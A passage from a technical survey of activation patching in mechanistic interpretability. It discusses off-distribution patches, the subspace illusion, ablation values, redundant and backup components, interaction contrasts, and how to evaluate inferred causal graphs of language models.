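The SAE result applies when the reconstruction replaces the whole activation. Adding the reconstruction error back, as Marks and colleagues do, leaves the activation unchanged until a feature is edited.

### Departures that later layers ignore

An off-distribution state is harmless if later layers process it as they would a normal one. If a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, adding any v with Wv = 0 has no effect, because W(h + v) = Wh. For example, if a layer uses only the sum of two numbers, a patch that raises one by 3 and lowers the other by 3 does not change the layer's output. Similarly, if a component's output depends only on whether a number is positive, patching that number to 7 has the same effect as patching it to 2, even if it never reaches 7 in normal runs.

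Grant and colleagues emphasise that the same departure from normal activations can be harmless for one claim and harmful for another. Suppose a patch raises two units by 1 each, and their effects on the output cancel. A label based on the output is unaffected, but labels based on the two units will both be "edge". For a claim about an edge between components, the departure is therefore harmless only if it leaves the receiving component unchanged, not just the output.

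### Departures that open an unused pathway

A small network that Grant and colleagues constructed shows how a patch can produce the expected answer by an abnormal route. The network has four inputs and three hidden units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, x₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

It assigns an input to class A if the sum of the units is positive, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The patch adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class B state.

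| State | Inputs | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch moves both B states into class A, as intended, but it moves the first one by activating u₃, which is zero on every natural state. A test for an edge into u₃ would find one, although u₃ plays no part in the network's ordinary behaviour.

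Grant and colleagues note that the effect disappears if the patched state is moved to the nearest mixture of natural class A states, which is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and has a sum of zero. But this mixture is not a natural state either, and the network assigns it to class B even though it lies halfway between two class A states. Projecting a patch this way can therefore remove one artefact and introduce another.

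Some departures cause visible changes only in certain contexts. Grant and colleagues add a class C, whose score is u₃ + c − 1, where c is a signal from elsewhere in the prompt. Class A now scores u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃, class B always scores 0.25, and A wins ties with B. The first patched state stays in class A until c exceeds 0.75, then switches to C. Without the patch, class C requires c to exceed 1.25. A researcher who tested only prompts with low values of c would miss the problem.

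### The subspace-patching illusion

The risk is greater when the researcher searches for a direction that has the desired effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x) and output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, while the second is connected to the output but dormant, meaning it is always zero when the network runs normally. Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and patches in the value from x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, which matches the normal output for x = 5. The patch produces this output without changing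 the third unit, because the variation in the disconnected unit activates the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. On the IOI task, they used DAS to look for a direction in the eighth-layer MLP that encodes the order of the two names. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, with 100% meaning no preference remained. Patching along the learned direction scored 46.7%, but patching the whole MLP scored −8%, a slight increase in the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the score fell to 13.5%. These weights map at least 2,304 of the MLP's 3,072 dimensions to zero, so a search could pick up many disconnected directions.

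A direction in the residual stream did much better, scoring 140.7%. It still scored 127.5% after Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the corresponding weights map to zero. They therefore consider patches to the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test also rejects directions that should pass. They apply it to the third unit of the three-unit network, which carries the signal. Removing the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output reduces the patched output from 5 to 1.8. But this calculation doesn't rescale the remaining direction to unit length. With rescaling, the patched output is 5 for both the third unit and the illusory direction. Neither version of the test singles out the illusory direction in this network, although the test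 may still be informative in a real MLP with many outputs.

Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share such a signal, so a patch that shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer. Whether or not "illusion" is the right word, the learned direction would get an edge to the output, while the MLP that contains it would get none on the same prompts.

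The discrepancy is common. *Whose Effect Is It?* compared patching DAS directions with patching whole states at 18,221 locations in six small language models, where each location is a layer and a region of the sentence. At 16,489 of them, patching the direction changed the output significantly more than patching the whole state. At 4,300 locations, the direction had an effect even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another region of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input.

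Patching one direction of a state can have a larger effect than patching the whole state. When the change in a state is small, the effects of its perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole change, so parts with opposite effects can cancel. Suppose the output equals the state's vertical coordinate, and the state moves one unit to the right between two prompts. Patching the whole state has no effect. Patching only along the upward diagonal moves the state half a unit right and half a unit up, which raises the output by 0.5. Patching only along the downward diagonal lowers it by 0.5. A search for the direction that raises the output most will find the upward diagonal.

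Most of the excess came from the training objective. In the last state before the output, DAS with its usual objective had a median effect 1.64 to 3.00 times that of replacing the entire input, depending on the model. When the objective instead rewarded matching the input's effect, the median gap was only 3%. SAE training does not reward effects on the output, so it should not select directions for their inflated effects. But patching a single SAE feature can still have a larger effect than patching the whole activation, because the same geometry applies.

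### Training patches to stay close to natural states

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce departures by adding a penalty, the counterfactual-latent loss, to DAS. For each patch, they find natural states that already have the combination of values the patch is supposed to create, and average them to get a target h*. If ĥ is the patched state, the penalty is

½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*)

The penalty is smallest when the two states have the same position and direction. In the seven-billion-parameter model, giving it a small weight brought the patched states closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate.

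They also tested a version that penalises departures only along the directions that carry the variables of interest. In this test, a small network sorted artificial states with two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise into ten classes. The average earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 with ordinary DAS to 0.007 with the penalty alone, and both versions were more than 99% accurate. In a harder test, they learned the directions on one group of classes and applied them to another with different spacing. The penalty improved accuracy on the second group. Across 30 training runs, the runs with larger departures tended to transfer less well (R² = 0.73).

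The method requires the researcher to know which variables a state represents in order to find suitable targets. The penalty discourages harmless departures as much as harmful ones, and Grant and colleagues warn that even a smaller departure can activate a normally unused pathway. The average of several natural states may itself be unnatural, like the midpoint of the two class A states above. The penalty also applies only to directions the researcher can adjust, so it cannot improve a patch to a fixed attention head or SAE feature.

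### Choosing a replacement value

Even when the components to patch are already fixed, the researcher can choose the replacement value. Suppose a component's output has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. Zero and double the average are both ten standard deviations from the average. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply features by up to 15, which here would put the output 140 standard deviations away. The average is close to many natural values. A value resampled from another prompt is one the component produces naturally, but it may not fit the rest of the state, as in the circle example.

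In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) explain that replacing a component's activation deletes information about the current prompt and may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Either effect can harm the network's predictions. To limit spoofing, they search for the constant value that does the least harm. They tested several replacements on the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the IOI task.

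| Replacement | Harm from the best constant, as a share of harm from this replacement (median component) | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Value from a random IOI prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Average over IOI prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from a matched prompt with different names | 88.9% | 1 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

Almost nine-tenths of the harm from zeroing a typical component therefore came from the inserted value rather than the missing information. Zeroing also ranked the components quite differently from resampling with matched prompts, so it would give many of them different labels. The choice of prompt matters in resampling, since a random prompt did more harm than inserting the average activation, while a matched prompt did only slightly more than the best constant. These figures measure harm, not distance from the network's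 normal activations. Spoofing can also occur without an off-distribution state, when a replacement makes the network treat one prompt like another.

Other researchers also regard zero as a poor default for transformers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value and repeats its main experiments with averages. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zeroing required larger circuits to maintain performance, probably because zeroing an irrelevant component disturbs later ones that matter. But *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeros did less damage than averages in image classifiers. Zero is also the most common value of an SAE feature, so setting a feature to zero is unusual only in combination with the other features active at the time.

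### Flagging suspect patches

A researcher can compare each patched activation with a sample of natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for three kinds of intervention in Gemma 3. The altered activations had a cosine similarity of more than 0.99 with the originals, and their lengths were between 0.91 and 1.10 times the original lengths. Interventions at a neighbouring token changed the activations by similar amounts but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence, which is good evidence against general disruption. It does not rule out the possibility that the patches activated a specific pathway the network normally leaves unused. Cosine similarity is also a coarse measure, since adding a perpendicular change one-tenth as long as the activation lowers it only to 0.995.

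Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for models that score answers, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which counts standard deviations while allowing for correlations between dimensions:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here *a* is the patched activation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of natural activations. The program flags a patch if D exceeds 2. It classifies the departure as harmless if the effect is less than 10% of the original difference between the two answers' scores, and harmful otherwise.

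Both thresholds would cause problems for edge labels. The models in Nadaf's experiments have 4,096-dimensional activations. If natural activations are roughly normally distributed, their typical distance from the mean is √4096 = 64, so a threshold of 2 would flag almost all of them. It would be better to set the threshold from natural activations, for example at the distance that only 1% of them exceed. The second rule treats any off-distribution patch with a large effect as suspect, including patches that reveal real edges. Nadaf's published experiments do not test either rule.

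Grant and colleagues propose a more direct check, also untested. It finds the natural states closest to the patched one, identifies the main directions in which they vary, and isolates the part of the patch that lies outside those directions. It then adds this part to other natural states. If the function of interest barely changes, the departure counts as harmless. For an edge label, that function would be the receiver's activation. The check could still miss a harmful departure whose effect appears only in contexts the researcher did not test.

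The comparison with whole-state patches in *Whose Effect Is It?* suggests another check for features. If patching one feature changes the receiver but patching the whole activation does not, the label should be rechecked. One extra run per prompt pair covers every feature at that location. The check can raise false alarms, because two features may have real effects that cancel each other.

### Why more labels do not remove the error

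A measured effect can be written as

measured effect = effect on ordinary inputs + distortion from the patch + sampling error

Using more prompts reduces only the sampling error. Suppose a candidate edge's effect on ordinary inputs is 0.05, the patch adds 0.10 to the measured effect, and the threshold for labeling it an edge is 0.10. More prompts narrow the interval around the measured effect of 0.15, so the researcher becomes more confident in the label "edge", which is wrong for ordinary inputs.

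Testing more pairs does not help either. Suppose 500 of 10,000 pairs are edges on ordinary inputs, and zeroing makes 5% of the other 9,500 look like edges. Testing every pair would find 975 edges, of which 475, or 49%, would be artefacts. A learner trained on a growing sample of these labels would approach the same 975 edges. Hill and colleagues' consistency theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns the labels the learner receives.

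Noè and colleagues found that a regression could tolerate many wrong labels, but they had chosen those labels at random. Errors from patching are likely to follow a pattern. If zeroing mainly causes false edges from components whose average output is far from zero, a learner can learn to predict the same false edges for untested pairs. Held-out patches would contain these errors too, so the learner's measured accuracy would be misleadingly high.

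### What to do with suspect labels

A semi-supervised learner can treat pairs with suspect labels as unlabelled, but discarding those labels can bias the sample. Suppose 50 of 500 tested pairs are edges, and a distance-based rule flags 60% of the edges and 10% of the non-edges. Discarding the flagged labels would leave 20 edges among 425 labelled pairs, lowering the share of edges from 10% to 4.7%. The learner would also have few labelled examples of the kinds of edge the rule tends to flag.

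The researcher could give a label less weight instead of discarding it. In MRCL, this would mean multiplying each tested pair's squared error by a reliability score. Weighting can help only if some labels are better than others. If every test sets the sender to zero and all the labels are distorted to a similar extent, changing their weights will not correct them.

Relabelling requires new experiments. A researcher could repeat each suspect test with a value from a matched prompt and use that result instead. If that takes too much compute, the researcher could run both tests on a random sample of pairs and train a model to predict the matched-prompt result from the original one, much as Guided-AP uses a few patches to correct gradient scores. However, some edges can only be tested off-distribution. In the chain with B = 2A, every patch that changes B alone is off-distribution, so rejecting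 all such patches would discard the only evidence that B affects C.

The last option is to define the edge by a fixed intervention, such as "zeroing *i* changes *j* by more than τ". The labels are then correct by definition, apart from sampling error, and the learner predicts the results of the same intervention on other pairs. Kendiukhov's map of Geneformer is a graph of this kind. Someone who plans to remove components can use such a graph, but would need further evidence to explain how the network handles ordinary inputs.

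Li and Janson tested one fixed intervention in circuit discovery, replacing edges with the best constants. The resulting circuits were smaller than those from earlier methods and predicted the full model's output more accurately. No known study has trained a learner to complete a network's graph and compared the results of discarding, down-weighting or relabelling suspect patches.

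## Edges whose effect depends on other edges

A label can be misleading even when the patch leaves the network in a normal state. Suppose component C is active whenever A or B is active, and both are active on the clean prompt. Corrupting only one of them has no effect on C because the other keeps it active, so both A → C and B → C are labeled "no edge". Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls this overdetermination and argues that changing one cause at a time will systematically miss such causes.

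### Separating "and" from "or"

Denoising would reveal both edges. The table compares the two patching directions when A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| How C depends on A and B | Fall in C when A is corrupted in a clean run | Rise in C when A is restored in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Active if both are | 1 | 0 |
| Active if either is | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 |

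Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this pattern to classify edges. They find one circuit by corrupting clean runs and another by restoring corrupted ones. "And" edges appear only in the first circuit, "or" edges only in the second, and additive edges in both. To check the classification, they removed one or two edges into the same component of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Removing one "or" edge barely changed the predictions. Removing two "and" edges harmed the predictions about as much as removing one, while removing two additive edges harmed them much more. The method works only if the two circuits have about the same number of edges. If one is much larger, some additive edges will appear only in that circuit and be misclassified.

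In a real network, everything else that differs between the two prompts plays the role of B. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured how much the effect of patching differed between the two directions for every head in GPT-2 small. Restoring one name mover head in corrupted runs raised the logit difference by 2.58, but corrupting the same head in clean runs lowered it by only 0.29. With a threshold of 1, the two directions would give this head opposite labels.

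The disagreement depends on how different the prompts are. When the corrupted IOI prompts simply swapped the names, the two directions ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically (rank correlation of 0.92). When the corrupted prompts used three different names, the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was only 0.15. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a bound that explains this:

|interaction| ≤ (change in the component) × (change in what bypasses it) × (maximum curvature of the later computation)

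Similar prompts make the first two factors small, but they can also hide important components. When clean runs were corrupted, one of the circuit's four induction heads ranked second among all heads with the three-name prompts, but none ranked in the top 26 with swapped names.

Benchmarks may overstate how well single patches work. Researchers often test circuit discovery on transformers compiled from short programs, because they know the correct circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 such programs. A method could therefore do well on these benchmarks even if it cannot handle redundancy.

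### Backups and compensation in language models

The best-known example of redundancy is in the IOI circuit. *Interpretability in the Wild* identified eight backup name movers, which seemed to take over when the researchers disabled the three main ones. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) found that removing the three main heads lowers the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

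*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported similar compensation between whole attention layers in Chinchilla 7B. This compensation must have a cause other than dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, because Chinchilla was trained without dropout. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout was why networks learn backups.

Some of this compensation doesn't require a backup. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of an early component P that adds x to a logit and a later component N that reads P's output and subtracts 0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. Removing P also removes N's subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. N follows the same rule as before, even though it appears to compensate for the damage. A graph with an edge from P to N and an edge from each to the output describes this completely, and single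 patches can find all three edges.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such standing opposition explains self-repair in general. They studied four language models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these core neurons gradually from their clean values towards their values on a statement with the opposite answer, and measured the contribution of later neurons and directions at each step. They fitted the line

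E(λ) = own + γλ

where E is the later unit's contribution to the correct verdict, λ is 1 for the clean value and −1 for the opposite one, and "own" is the part that does not depend on the core neurons. If γ is negative, the unit opposes the core neurons.

Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at other values well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. A backup that switches on only after damage would have produced a flat line followed by a rise. Of 81 later units, 68 clearly depended on the core neurons, with 52 opposing them and 16 reinforcing them. The weights also partly indicated how strong the dependence was. The alignment between what a core neuron writes and what the later unit reads had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the size of γ, so a learner could use weights to predict this form of compensation. However, the evidence comes mainly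 from one task, and from units that Ahmad and colleagues selected because their output weights promoted or suppressed words about truth or falsity.

Dormant backups would be much harder to predict. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-patch effect as an irrelevant component. To find backups, they measure each head's effect before and after removing the main heads, called name movers, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking placed a documented backup above another head 94% of the time (AUC of 0.941). Using only the intact network, ranking by effect achieved an AUC of 0.603, and the best gradient method achieved 0.665. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC of their ranking fell to 0.40, so the backups were specific to the name movers.

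It is unclear how many of the IOI backups are dormant. Ahmad and colleagues could test ten of the circuit's heads with their method, and found that seven followed the linear rule and opposed the changed signal. Vaidyanathan and colleagues disabled the main name movers and found that one backup's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, another changed from harming the right answer to helping it, and three others had almost the same effect as before. The studies used different replacement values, which may account for some of the disagreement.

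*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also found compensation outside the IOI circuit. Removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time gradually increased the net contribution of backup heads and weakened heads that suppress copying. When the study removed the retrieval heads' signal only from the direct inputs of selected later heads, the backups hardly responded. Path patching those direct connections could therefore give "no edge" labels even though the backups respond, through other routes, to the loss of the retrieval heads.

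Some behaviours have no obvious backup circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for backups in four models. It removed the edges of the circuit it had found for animacy (whether something is alive), then searched the remaining graph with the same gradient method. It found no strong, compact replacement in any of the models, though a search with a different objective or a much larger set of edges might still have revealed a backup.

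### States that single patches do not reach

Redundancy is one example of a broader limitation that Ankush Kadu and colleagues analyse in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* They ask which explanations of a network researchers could distinguish using only the internal states that a set of patches produces.

Take an edge from A to B, and let the numbers a and b represent their activations. If B = A and both are zero on the clean prompt, patching A to 2 also changes B to 2. Patching B to 3 leaves A at zero. Single patches therefore reach only two lines, b = a and a = 0. Now compare two formulas for the output:

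Y = a + b and Y = a + b + a(b − a)

The last term is zero when only A or only B is patched, so both formulas give the same result in those cases. Setting A to 2 gives 4, and setting B to 3 gives 3. But setting A to 2 and B to 3 together gives 5 under the first formula and 7 under the second.

To measure how much single patches leave open, Kadu and colleagues count the coefficients of all the formulas under consideration. A cubic polynomial in a and b has ten coefficients. Along one line it becomes a cubic in one variable, which has four. The two lines meet at the clean state, so together they determine 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 independent quantities and leave three of the ten undetermined. With k components and polynomials of degree d, the number left undetermined is

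C(d + k, k) − (1 + kd)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For cubics in five components, this is 56 − 16 = 40, or 71%. For quadratics in all 156 heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, it would be 12,403 − 313 = 12,090, which is exactly one unknown interaction for each pair.

These counts assume that every connection is affine, meaning that B is a multiple of A plus a constant. If the connection passes through a normalisation layer, single patches miss only polynomial terms of degree five or higher. With the softmax and gated connections that Kadu and colleagues analysed, single patches miss no polynomial terms, because the curve along which B responds satisfies no polynomial equation. These results assume ideal connections and unlimited measurements, so single patches may still provide very weak evidence about an interaction.

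Kadu and colleagues tested this in 185 runs with GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In each run, they patched the outputs of two attention layers, separately and together, and summarised each output as one number. Single patches always gave some information about every cubic formula, because the recorded states were scattered around the ideal lines. But in 171 runs, the mean square of the interaction term that the connection predicted was more than ten times larger under joint patches than under single ones. An interaction of this form would therefore typically change the output more than three times as much in a joint patch as in a single one. In 180 runs, the advantage of joint patching was larger for this term than for 95% of randomly chosen terms.

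This comparison shows how detectable an interaction would be if it existed, but not whether the models contain one. It is also valid only if both designs patch over the same range of values. When the single patches went beyond the values found on other prompts and the joint patches did not, joint patching seemed to give weaker evidence about at least one term in 105 runs. Matching the ranges reduced this to nine runs.

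### The four-point contrast

To find out whether an interaction exists, a researcher can run the missing combinations. Let Y(u, v) be the output when A has the replacement value u and B has the replacement value v, and let 0 mean that a component keeps its clean value. The four-point contrast is

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

T measures how much the effect of patching B changes when A is patched too. For the table above, with C as the output and both replacements taken from the corrupted prompt, T is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 for "and", 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1 for "or", and 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 0 for the average.

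For an edge from A to B, the researcher has to hold B at its clean value to measure Y(u, 0), because an ordinary patch gives A's total effect. Suppose B = A, the output is A + B, and both components are 1 on the clean prompt. Setting A to zero lowers the output by 2, and setting B to zero lowers it by 1. Setting both to zero lowers it by 2, not by the sum of 3, because the ordinary patch to A already includes its effect through B. With B held at 1, patching A lowers the output by only 1, and the two separate effects sum to the joint effect of 2.

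Kadu and colleagues measured the contrast between S-inhibition heads and name movers in GPT-2 small. They tested twelve pairs of heads on three prompts, with 256 combinations of replacement values for each pair and prompt. Averaged over combinations by root mean square, the contrast in the median run was 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. The largest contrast in a run was much greater, typically 17.4% of the effect.

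They set two limits on the contrast in advance, then repeated the experiment on 24 new prompts from eight templates. The contrast stayed within both limits for every template. The stricter limit was 1% of the full range of the name mover's effect. This range is several times larger than the typical effect, so the limit is looser than it may appear.

The experiment has two important limitations:

- **It fixes the name mover's output.** This excludes the S-inhibition heads' known influence on what the name movers write. The result shows only that the rest of the network combines the two heads' outputs almost additively.
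- **The comparison with other heads is unresolved.** Kadu and colleagues also paired the name movers with early heads that have no known role in the task. In most of these control runs, the contrast was too close to the computer's rounding error to measure reliably. They therefore can't say whether the small interaction in the circuit is unusual.

The result is compatible with the larger dependencies Vaidyanathan and colleagues found when they let later heads recompute. After they corrupted one S-inhibition head, corrupting either of the two negative name movers had only about half its usual effect. Corrupting the S-inhibition head had probably already changed their outputs, which would be the effect of an ordinary edge between components and not a failure of additivity.

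Estimating the contrast from single patches instead of measuring it would be risky. Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic polynomial to the single-patch results and used it to predict the contrasts. The predictions had a median error of 7.45 logits, whereas assuming no interaction gave an error of 0.01.

### What yes-or-no labels leave out

A complete and correct set of edges may not be enough to predict the effect of an intervention. In the first table, all three versions of C depend on A and B, so all three have the same graph. But removing A switches C off in one, has no effect in another and halves C in the third.

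Mueller gives an everyday example of the same problem. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder causes the ducking, and the ducking saves the hiker, but the boulder does not cause the survival. The edge from ducking to survival exists only when there is a boulder.

The sign of an effect can also depend on the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that disabling the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already disabled. A fixed label therefore can't describe both results, even if it includes a plus or minus sign.

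These problems affect the learner as well as the finished graph. Chen and colleagues found that "or" edges almost always come from heads with the same function, so these edges may have similar descriptions. But ACDC often deletes one of two redundant edges and keeps the other, depending on which it tests first. If two pairs have identical descriptions and opposite labels, MRCL cannot fit both. If every label instead comes from corrupting one component in an intact network, both redundant edges are labeled "no edge", and the learner will predict the same for similar edges. As with off-distribution patches, held-out tests would not expose the mistake.

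A researcher could reduce the problem by testing each edge in both directions and recording the two results separately. The learner could then predict whether an edge is additive, an "and" edge or an "or" edge. Testing in both directions doubles the number of runs and does not show which components interact.

Measuring that for every pair takes much longer. GPT-2 small has 12,090 pairs of heads and MLPs. With two extra runs per pair and the earlier speed of a thousand runs a second, measuring one contrast for each on 100 prompt pairs would take about 40 minutes. The model's 32,000 connections form about 512 million pairs, which would take more than three years. A pairwise test can also miss a third backup, and testing larger groups of connections would take even longer. Gong and colleagues' method avoids testing every combination, but the researcher has to know which main components to remove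 first.

### Predicting joint effects from single ones

Joint tests are unnecessary if the effects are additive. Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf (2025), in *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models*, prove that observational data and single interventions are enough to determine the average result of intervening on all the variables together if the outcome has the form

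Y = f₁(A₁, C₁) + f₂(A₂, C₂) + … + U

Each function f can be nonlinear. C₁ is a hidden common cause of A₁ and Y, C₂ is a hidden common cause of A₂ and Y, and U is independent noise. The variables must also cover the same range of values in every experiment.

An example from the same paper shows why additivity is necessary. A₁ is on exactly when a hidden cause C is on, and A₂ can be on only if both A₁ and C are. In one system, the outcome requires A₁, A₂ and C. In the other, it requires only A₂ and C. Forcing A₂ on alone does not distinguish the systems, because A₁ is on whenever C is. Forcing A₁ off alone does not either, because A₂ then goes off too. Only forcing A₁ off and A₂ on together distinguishes them, because the outcome can then occur in the second system but not in the first.

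In a neural network, the prompt is a common cause of all the components, which violates the requirement for separate hidden causes. Comparing patched and unpatched runs on the same prompt avoids this problem, leaving additivity as the main assumption. Single patches are then enough in the example where the output is A + B, because the researcher can find A's direct effect by subtracting its effect through B from its total effect.

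In simulations with five variables, Kekić and colleagues needed more than ten times as many samples with single interventions to match the accuracy of a model trained directly on joint interventions. If joint patches are as easy to run as single ones, running some of them may therefore be better.

Joint patches can also show whether an additive model is good enough. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, recommends starting with the simplest model, testing it on held-out joint interventions, and adding pairwise interactions only if they reduce the error. For interventions on refusal in Qwen-2.5-7B, an additive model explained 98.3% of the variation in the held-out results, and adding pairwise interactions brought no detectable improvement. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, interactions were necessary. Of the three pairs of head groups Erramilli tested, the interaction between name movers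 and negative name movers improved prediction the most.

Effects may also be additive between groups of components but not within them. Kekić and colleagues prove that joint interventions on each group are then enough, with no need to intervene on different groups together. A researcher could patch the name movers and their backups together as one group, which would reveal their shared effect on the output even if each head appeared unimportant alone. But the researcher would have to know which heads back each other up, and that might not be clear from the individual edge labels.

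## How to test a completed graph

A completed graph contains both edges that a researcher has tested and edges that a learner has predicted. The researcher can test the graph in several ways, and it can pass one test and fail another. One test is to compare the predictions with patching results that the learner never saw. Another is to use a network whose wiring is known in advance. The most common test in circuit research is to keep only the circuit, corrupt everything else, and check whether the behaviour survives.

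### Which results to hide

Hiding some of the patching results is the simplest test, but the score depends heavily on which results the researcher hides.

Suppose a graph has 100 senders with 100 possible receivers each. Ten senders are hubs that affect half of their receivers, and the other 90 affect none. If the researcher hides random pairs, a crude predictor can score each hidden pair by the fraction of its sender's tested pairs that are edges. Its AUC will be about 0.97, because 9,000 of the 9,500 non-edges come from senders with no edges. If the researcher instead hides every pair from certain senders, the predictor has no tested pairs from those senders to use, and its AUC falls to 0.5.

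| Hidden results | When the test matches actual use |
|---|---|
| Random pairs | The tested pairs cover most senders |
| Every pair from some senders | Most senders have no tested pairs |
| All results on some kinds of prompt | The graph will describe behaviour on new text |
| All results from another network | Nobody will patch the new network |

In GPT-2 small, a thousand tests can cover each of the 156 heads and MLPs several times, so holding out random pairs is a fair test if the label is a connection's effect on the output. With 32,768 SAE features, the same thousand tests would leave at least 31,768 senders untested, so the right design is to hold out every test of some senders, as Hill and colleagues did with whole rows of the yeast data. Even then, some receivers respond to almost any sender, so the learner should also have to beat a predictor that uses only how often each receiver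 responds.

New prompts can also change the result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a task in which a language model reads a random sequence of words, sees its beginning again, and must continue it. The researchers used ACDC to extract circuits from prompts with rarer or more common words. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits from common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. A test on common words alone would have missed this loss. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, the circuits from common words transferred better in four of the five models, so it is hard to guess in advance which prompts will give circuits that transfer better.

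Testing on another network is the most demanding design. It is unnecessary if the researcher only wants to complete the graph of a network they can patch.

### Counting false edges when real ones are rare

Suppose 1% of 10,000 pairs are edges, and a learner correctly reports 90% of the edges but also wrongly reports 5% of the non-edges. It reports 90 of the 100 edges and 495 of the 9,900 non-edges, so only 90 of its 585 predicted edges, or about 15%, are real. If the learner gives only yes-or-no answers, its AUC is 0.925, which is high even though most of its predicted edges are false.

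The AUC compares one edge with one non-edge at a time, so it ignores how many non-edges there are. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, the share of predicted edges that are real (the precision) changes enormously:

| Share of pairs that are edges | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 2.5% | 32% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.2% (68 of 32,000) | 4% |

The 2.5% row matches the minimum that Hill and colleagues set for their yeast data. They needed enough edges to estimate a detection rate, but a test set with extra edges makes precision look higher than it will be in use. The researcher should keep the natural share of edges or weight the results to match it.

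Precision is easy to check in a neural network. In this example, patching 100 randomly chosen predicted edges is enough to estimate it to within about seven percentage points. Estimating how many edges the learner missed takes far more work. The ten missed edges are scattered among 9,415 predicted non-edges, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one of them.

### Networks with known wiring

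Held-out patching experiments share any flaws in the experiments used for training, so they cannot expose those flaws. Testing the method on a network whose causal edges are already known provides an independent check.

One way to get such a network is to compile it with Tracr, which turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that carries out the program. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that these transformers are very unlike trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero and their features never share directions.

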